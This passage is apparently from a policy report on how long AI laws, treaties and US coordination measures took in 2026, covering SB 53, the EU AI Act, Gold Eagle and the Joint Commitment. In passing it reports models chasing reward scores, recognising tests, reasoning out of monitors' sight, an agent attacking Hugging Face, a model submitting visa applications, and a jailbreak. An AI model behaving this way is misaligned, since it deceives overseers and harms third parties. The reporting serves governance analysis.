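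The third is about safety. If companies had to stop improving pretraining, the first stage of training, they would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. In its automated tests of the 5.5 batch, the models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it may be weaker than it looks, since Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was in a test. OpenAI worries that models with better pretraining can do more of their reasoning where no monitor can read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks the monitors will improve as well.

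Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of limits that would apply to its own models, and these comparisons use its own capability index. But the losses for GPT-4.5 and o3 are OpenAI's figures, and few people who have used both would call GPT-4.5 stronger.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check these measurements on unreleased models. The list is sensible, but companies would still have to agree on what to do when the measurements conflict, as loss and capability already have.

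### How much time is left

Forecasters with much the same data disagree by more than a decade. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expected AI at least as good as the top experts in every field to follow by 2030, or plausibly as early as 2027.

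Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that these systems prove results but show very little sign of asking powerful new questions. Patel replies that this limitation matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. An AI that tries thousands of ideas and keeps what works could make a lot of progress without a new theory.

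Progress on well-defined problems is weak evidence of progress in the everyday work of a laboratory. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from public test scores are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times longer than those Google sees. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

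Patel accepts part of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI every day at work says it looks nothing like what the essay describes, and Patel answers that current models do lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Epoch AI had tested one such ability in July by having models play a complex board game repeatedly, and saw little evidence that they learned from experience. A laboratory might not need models that learn this way if it can train a new one every few months, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

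In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance before 2029 above 50%. Both thought the difference was fairly small and agreed that a serious plan is needed at either probability.

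They're right about that because ways to coordinate take time to build. If Patel's shortest estimate is correct, even a voluntary testing body that takes six months to set up would come too late. Even on Erdil's much less urgent view, a law that took three years from December 2026 would have about a one-in-five chance of coming into force after the event it was supposed to prepare for.

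## How long laws, rules and treaties take

Laws vary widely in how long they take, though three years is a reasonable guess. China had a binding rule on generative AI four months after publishing the draft, while the last of the EU's duties for high-risk AI will start more than seven years after the European Commission proposed them. This is partly because some laws need many more people to agree than others. The figure also depends on when the count starts and ends, because a bill can fail and come back under another number, and a law can pass years before anyone has to obey it.

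### From four months to seven years

The table counts whole months from the first public proposal to the first day on which a duty binds someone.

| Instrument | First proposal | Adoption | First binding duty | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| California's SB 53, counted alone | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
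| SB 53, counted from the vetoed SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Counted from signing | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | 6 (audits at least 17) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 (originally 63) |
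| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 87 |

The Illinois count leaves out the time the legislature spent on the law, so it makes the process look faster than it was. Illinois was the first state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but those audits start a year after the law's other duties.

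The time SB 53 took can reasonably be counted from at least three starting points. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, a year before it took effect. He had already carried SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill on 29 September 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The process took 23 months if counted from the introduction of SB 1047, and less than six if counted from July 2025, when Wiener added the transparency duties that form the core of SB 53.

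The longest count is the best guide for a legislature starting from nothing, because much of the debate took place over the failed bill. The time for a state that copies California's text might be closer to the shortest count.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in about three months. Governor Kathy Hochul took another six to sign it, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and companies then had a year to prepare.

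The EU's AI Act took 38 months to get from proposal to adoption, and its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, will take about 42 more to apply. The duties on general-purpose models applied sooner, in August 2025, though the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until a year later. That was 51 months after the Act was proposed, but these duties were a late addition. They applied 26 months after the European Parliament first voted for detailed duties on such models, in June 2023.

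The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal amendment to the Act. The Commission had proposed it the previous November, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), so the process took eight months. EU institutions can evidently legislate quickly when the change is narrow and a deadline is near, though it helped that this change gave companies more time, which they seldom oppose.

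The omnibus also added new bans, including one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, dates the bans to 2 December 2026. The EU therefore created a new binding duty in a little over a year, much less time than the original Act took.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the duties were postponed partly so that companies would have the technical standards before the duties began. The standards turn a general instruction, such as managing risk, into steps that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check. Legislators had already decided on the duties, but the standards were still being designed.

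China's measures went through the same stages much faster. Its internet regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. Seven agencies issued the final text in July, and it took effect the next month. Even that short consultation changed the rules. The draft made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data, but the final text instead required companies to take effective measures to improve it. It also exempted systems not offered to the public.

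Chinese officials also applied the rules quickly. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August, after getting approval. Officials could move fast because they already had a registry of algorithms, set up in 2022, and didn't need a vote in a legislature.

### A second wait for American rules

Congress often leaves a federal agency to write the binding details of a law, so companies may wait years for the agency's rules after the law passes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 such rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO cautioned that its information was limited.

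The average ranged from about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the Food and Drug Administration, according to a letter about the findings (Towns 2009). The SEC was the only one of these agencies that didn't have to send its rules to the White House for review. That may explain some of its speed, but the study covered too few rules per agency to separate the effect of review from the difficulty of the subject. President Trump extended White House review to independent agencies, including the SEC, in 2025. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which was never exempt.

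Other studies give shorter times. A study by the consumer group Public Citizen, reported in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), found that an economically significant rule took about two and a half years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median at only 13 months, though that includes some rules that agencies issued instantly. It argues that long delays are a problem of particular agencies. The workplace safety agency finished just four rules in the period, and they took a decade on average. A first federal rule on frontier models would probably be nearer to the slow end, because the subject is new and some companies would fight it.

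The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is a rule on reporting cyberattacks, which is badly late. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act became law on 15 March 2022. It required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) to propose a rule within two years and finish it within 18 months of the proposal, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Even on schedule, the rule would have taken about three and a half years.

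CISA nearly met the first deadline, publishing its draft on 4 April 2024. The draft would cover more than 300,000 organisations, according to *Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure Delayed to 2026*. The final rule was due in October 2025, but CISA first postponed it to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). In February 2026 CISA invited more comments. A lapse in its department's funding then delayed the public meetings until June. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the new target of September.

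CISA's cyber incident reporting rule would give a hacked company 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. On 4 September 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) said only that the rule "may finally be taking shape". It was still unfinished on 21 September, according to *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (Bright Defense, 2026). The law requiring the rule had been signed 54 months earlier.

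California avoided this second wait by writing SB 53's main duties into the statute. The law gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state had to set up a way to receive reports, but no agency had to spend years defining the duty. This is largely why SB 53 could take effect three months after Newsom signed it.

### Geneva, Paris and Manchester

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, countries meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. They gave themselves two more years. Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the agreed text says "elaborating", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Whether the instrument will be binding won't be settled until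 the end of the process.

Most governments wanted more than this. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the weapons convention under which they met decides by consensus among its 128 members, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

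Negotiators spend very little of the time drafting. Before the conference, Løvold (2026) described two rival timetables in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, while Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The slower plan amounts to six working weeks over two years. Diplomats need some of the time between meetings to consult their governments and look for compromises, but governments that badly wanted an agreement could meet far more often.

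An outside deadline had little effect on the talks on autonomous weapons. In October 2023 Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked countries to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). By March 2026 the chair of the expert talks expected countries to miss that deadline, ThePrint reported. Guterres has since called for a global AI framework within a year, and setting a deadline won't be enough to achieve it.

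Even after countries agreed on a text, it would take time to enter into force. Countries adopted the weapons convention's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, in November 2003, and it entered into force three years later. A protocol on autonomous weapons that took as long would become binding in about 2031.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how quickly governments can agree when they don't have to wait for reluctant ones. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026, with about 50 people joining by video, and the declaration came out the same day, though officials must have prepared the text beforehand. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed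 nine companies and nine governments, including three new ones: Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The wording was still changing on the day. Canada's copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification.

Some of the promises are substantial. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which would cover the unreleased models that announcements miss. The signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of test methods and results. None of these promises has a date. On incident reporting, the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so governments haven't yet decided to build one.

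In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that there are no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was weak. It could still be useful among its signatories, particularly if Anthropic and OpenAI begin sharing alerts with several governments, but it can't assure either company about what Google is doing.

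Britain hopes to bring in the missing countries. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves science and medicine but is kept from bad actors.

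Burnham set no date for agreeing the Compact, but the presidency gives it a natural limit of about 13 months from that speech. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so there may be something specific to discuss early on. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) places the 2027 summit in Manchester.

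The G20 also works by consensus, so the Compact could run into the same trouble as the Geneva talks. The G20 has fewer governments than those talks but includes most of the powerful ones. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both might sign a summit text that says only that humans should stay in control, but a promise to let foreign experts inspect models would be much harder to get.

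Burnham's approach could also be slow, because Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). If ministers waited for a summit late in 2027 and Parliament then moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law's first duties would take effect near the end of 2028. Drafting the bill during the negotiations would save some of that time, but ministers might have to rewrite it.

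### Laws measured in record models

In 2025, a new model set the record on Epoch AI's index every 56 days on average. Dividing a law's duration by 56 days estimates how many times the best public model would change between the law's first proposal and its first duty. For SB 53, which took 359 days, the estimate is about 6.4.

The number of gaps is about 2 for China's measures, 12 for the RAISE Act, and 12 for SB 53 if counted from SB 1047. For the EU, it is 28 for the duties on general-purpose models, 43 for the high-risk duties on stand-alone systems, and nearly 48 for those on systems inside products. Illinois's first duties will start about 3 gaps after signing. The American cyber rule was still unfinished in late September, after 29 gaps.

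The estimate works well for SB 53, because the record changed six times in 2025, but it can be far off for other periods. China wrote its measures during the year when GPT-4 led the index, so the true number of record changes was zero. The EU figure is probably much too high for the same reason. The ratio also counts a near-tie between two models the same as the arrival of Mythos, and it leaves out what companies use internally.

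The ratio shows that the best models will be unfamiliar by the time a duty applies. If drafters describe today's systems in detail, that description will be several records out of date by then. The law may still be useful, though. Consumers are now using the Sherman Act of 1890 against AI companies, because it forbids a kind of agreement between competitors, whatever they sell.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents. Those duties will make as much sense for a model in 2030 as for one in 2025. The law's computing threshold is the part most likely to become outdated. The state's technology department must review such definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would still have to pass any change.

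Rules that leave out models altogether have gaps, as the EU found with its 2021 proposal. China's measures cover services offered to the public, so they can still work when model designs change, but they don't apply to a dangerous model that a company keeps for internal use.

Broad wording also means that somebody must later decide what it requires in practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for those models began. The standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time, so the EU had to postpone the duties for those systems. Legislators can write precise rules that take effect quickly but soon become outdated, or general rules that last longer but need years of further work by agencies and standards bodies.

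### Why some cases were quick

Executive power explains some of the speed. Chinese regulators could issue their measures themselves, and the June order's 60 days began when the president signed it. But CISA is also an executive agency, and its rule has taken more than four years. Executive power saves time mainly when the executive can also skip the procedures that let outsiders object.

American agencies sometimes issue rules without first publishing a draft for comment. GAO analyzed 123 major rules and found that for 84 of them, agencies cited a statute that allowed or required them to skip the draft, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for a draft. Agencies often asked for comments after issuing the rule but did not always respond to them. A short deadline from Congress can therefore produce a binding rule within months, because the agency skips the stage at which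 smaller companies and the public could have commented on a draft.

Narrowing a law's scope saves time with fewer drawbacks. The omnibus mostly moved dates and simplified existing duties. SB 53 passed after Wiener dropped the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and it mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. Leaving those parts out matters because SB 53 lets California find out that a company's safety plan is weak but gives it no power to stop the model's release.

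Voluntary terms save the most time because anyone who disagrees can decline to join. They were enough for a declaration in Paris, but they aren't enough when the main worry is a company that won't join.

The quick binding laws also built on a failed bill, another state's text or an existing registry. Congress could similarly build on the state laws by copying their reporting deadlines into a federal statute and leaving the thresholds to an agency that can revise them. Companies would then have to report serious incidents while the agency was still working out the harder definitions.

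## What the United States built between April and December 2026

In 2026 American officials and AI companies tried to build coordination within months, mostly without waiting for a new law. Their record from April to December is the closest available test of a short deadline. In this section, day 0 is 7 April, when Anthropic disclosed what its model Claude Mythos Preview could do, and day 240 is 3 December, when six companies accepted dates for their safety promises.

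Officials came close to meeting the two deadlines that outsiders could check, for a clearinghouse and a review framework. But the mechanisms working by December mostly relied on people already employed at the agencies, companies and evaluators involved, and several of these mechanisms had never appeared in a government plan. The table shows which stage of build time each mechanism had reached.

| Mechanism | Decided | Furthest stage by early December |
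|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Before day 0 | Operating by day 0 |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Day 56 | Operating by day 98, at least for intake |
| Framework for reviewing models | Day 56 | Partly designed, though officials called it complete by day 116 |
| Joint Commitment | Day 175 | Decided, with the first staffing dates on day 268 |
| Freeze on Anthropic's models | June | Operating overnight, with no agreed design |
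| Reviews of individual models | No public decision | Operating by day 93 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Day 158 | Operating by day 191 |
| Handling of cryptography findings | No public decision | Operating by day 242 |

### Mythos and the start of the clock

Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's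 servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

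Many of the partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before Anthropic announced the project, so the project was running before the public knew the model existed. Anthropic could move this fast on its own because it owned the model and chose who could use it. But it couldn't make a hospital install a patch or stop a rival from releasing an equally capable model.

Counting from 7 April makes the government look slightly faster than it was, because Anthropic had already been discussing Mythos's abilities with some US officials for an unknown length of time.

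Anthropic expected that defending the world's software would take years, and that AI would advance substantially within months. It promised a public report within 90 days, and suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to do such work. The government responded eight weeks later with a clearinghouse inside the Treasury.

### What the June order required

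President Trump signed the June order on day 56. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the order's text was almost the same as a draft Politico had published on 22 May, so most of the decisions had taken no more than 45 days. This was quick partly because the order created no new agency, spent no new money and forced no company to do anything.

The first tasks were due within 30 days, by 2 July. Agencies had to strengthen the government's own cyber defences, look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws, and form the clearinghouse. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, also had to help local organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get better security tools, which could include covered frontier models.

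The second group was due within 60 days, by 1 August. One part was a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for deciding which models count as covered. The other was the voluntary framework, which the Federal Register text divides into three things a developer would be able to do:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
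3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the early access to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and companies and officials had to negotiate how long a review should last. If the framework had existed that spring and Anthropic had taken part, officials could have examined Mythos before anyone in Project Glasswing used it.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer can ignore all three steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or reviews were too short to find the risks. It also warned that a federal store of sensitive details of models and cyber threats would be a target for attackers.

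Funding was uncertain as well. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its budget for 2027.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had already included tasks similar to some of this work, but Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* notes that Biden's order had required companies to share the results of safety tests, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. The same problem set off the crisis over Anthropic's models in June 2026. Executive orders let a president start a mechanism quickly and a later president end it just as quickly, and the day count doesn't include the time lost in starting again.

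### Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July (day 98), 12 days after the deadline. Agencies may well have formed it on time and publicised it later, because the announcement described it as already receiving reports of software flaws, ranking them and coordinating checks. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* also called it "already operative".

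The agencies began intake six weeks after the order, which is fast. By the White House's account, they used powers and resources they already had, so they didn't have to wait for Congress to fund new posts. But they had not publicly settled some basic matters when they began. At the launch, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) said it was unclear how private companies would join, what rules would govern the sharing of information or how the government would protect it. These questions matter to a bank deciding whether to report a security flaw in its own systems.

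The government promised patching at a speed and scale never seen before, but its announcement gave no numbers for flaws received or repaired. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the promises were overblown, though they said the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

That would be useful even if Gold Eagle did nothing else, because organisations were disclosing several times as many serious flaws in June as before Mythos, and a hospital with two technicians can't patch everything at once. The clearinghouse was handling intake and sorting by day 98, but there is little evidence yet that it gets patches installed sooner.

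Borrowed staff are also easier to lose. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported in late November that the White House was reorganising its cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up. Under the June order, White House cyber officials help to run the clearinghouse and to choose covered models, so the reorganisation could slow both.

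### A framework that companies had to remember

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework was finished but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was now talking to "many more" companies.

The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies met officials in Washington to go through the text. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the text the current draft but could not establish whether it was final. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Companies that might have to follow it were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident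 reporting guidelines*.

The order classified the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. The White House official answered that unclassified material need not be something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

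On 9 September, day 155, a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The letter, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), was signed by groups that rarely agree on regulation, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They argued that early access to models could give the government power to restrict what the public may use, and that Congress needed the details while writing its own rules. They also feared that secrecy would favour the largest companies, a form of the capture argument. The framework was still unpublished later that month.

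There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a company that knows the test can train a model to look weaker on it. It is much harder to justify not telling small developers which office to call.

Sources told Axios that companies that had seen the document still didn't know how to engage the government, who would review the models or what counted as a covered frontier model. One source summarised the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The order had given agencies until 1 August to define the term.

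The framework's first step is to ask whether a model is covered, and without a usable definition a developer can't tell when to ask. A vague definition does, however, leave room for judgement about new kinds of model.

The final copy also had no process for companies to publicly report harm their models cause before release. OpenAI's agents had done this kind of harm to Hugging Face, but OpenAI disclosed the attack only 11 days before the framework was due, when the agencies had already been drafting for seven weeks. The agencies could still have postponed that part or promised an amendment, but the White House replied only that it "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on implementation.

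The framework's design was therefore incomplete. Some missing parts, such as a contact office and a reporting form, would have taken a few days to add. The definition is harder to write because it requires deciding how much hacking ability is too much.

### From a pledge to dates

On 29 September, day 175, Trump and executives from six companies signed the Joint Commitment. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and Hiscott and Hendrycks also use that title. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence".

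The text is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company is supposed to have:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
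- **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the controls.
- **A committee of independent board members** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This covers more dangers than the June order, which deals only with cyber capabilities, and covers training as well as release. If the companies carried it out, the controls would apply to internal models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

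However, under most of the plan, six companies each supervise themselves. The only coordination is a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards. Trump said AI companies should police themselves, and the signatories agreed only that it "may eventually make sense" to turn the measures into law.

Two weeks later, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato is usually sceptical of regulation, so these reservations carry some weight.

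The accord went 65 days without dates. In the meantime, the White House created a task force to deal with the companies. Trump announced it on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission enforces antitrust law, so companies that fear an antitrust case now deal directly with one of the enforcers. The chairman's involvement would not stop a private lawsuit like the one consumers filed in September.

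The force took its first action before it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces that action to an incident at Anthropic in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model under test submitted visa applications. By 16 October, the force had told AI companies to report incidents and had begun work under a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120 days began when the force adopted its charter, they end in mid-February 2027.

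The framework should have included an instruction to report incidents, but one came only about 11 weeks later. A new accident seems to have prompted it, after the August deadline had failed to produce one.

Staffing lagged behind all this. CAISI, the government's main testing centre, had an operating budget of $15 million in July, less than a fifth of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who is also affiliated with Cato, told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government.

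CAISI also got a new name that includes "Super Intelligence", and it became somewhat unclear who directs its work. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That may speed up decisions, but it raised concerns about the centre's independence. Its test results would be less convincing if the people who negotiate with the companies also supervised the testers.

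The six companies finally accepted dates at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The last column matches each date to a stage of build time.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 (day 268) | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Staffing |
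| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Staffing |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Designing |
| 31 January 2027 (day 299) | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Designing |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises | Operating |

The deadlines fall in an odd order. A company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may have little to audit against in January. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so it could be reviewing compliance with rules that are a few days old.

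The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and still have no audit a year later. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no date for fully implementing the safeguards, no definition of the "critical areas" to monitor and no clear penalty for being late. The White House wrote only that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments.

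The dates are still an improvement, because in October nobody could say that a company was late, and on 1 January anyone can ask each of the six to name its auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The meeting would have strengthened the agreement more if the companies had also agreed to publish a summary of each audit by, say, the end of June.

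Finding six good auditors within four weeks could be difficult. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and the best known already work with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI may name evaluators they already use, if the White House accepts them as auditors. The December date would then be harder to meet for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which replaced xAI on the December list).

### What worked outside the plan

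The government began reviewing new models before the framework meant to organise those reviews was in place. In June, Amazon told officials about a jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. This led to the overnight freeze on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which officials lifted after working with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security.

The freeze took effect before anyone had designed rules for it. Officials and companies had no shared idea of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify it. Almost every large model has some jailbreaks, and most are minor. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that a standard way to rate their severity might have prevented the export controls.

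OpenAI was the next company to work closely with the government, before it widely released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, day 93. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive and said there would be things to improve because "this was our first time through it". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. On 21 July Google said it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

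Officials had thus dealt with models from three companies before the framework's 1 August deadline. A clear framework would mainly have made the reviews predictable. Without one, companies faced what Axios described as export-control threats and talks with several agencies that sometimes disagreed.

These reviews were formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government take its main rival's best models off the market, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate. The freeze probably did more to secure participation than anything in the June order. It also makes the reviews weaker evidence for voluntary coordination, since they may depend on companies' fear of a power that officials used without agreed rules.

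Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators without any threat from the government. Amodei committed the company to them on 12 September, day 158, and on 15 October it announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

The announcement came 33 days after the public commitment, but the build took longer. METR's findings were circulating by mid-November and drew on about three months inside the company, so the work seems to have begun before Amodei's essay.

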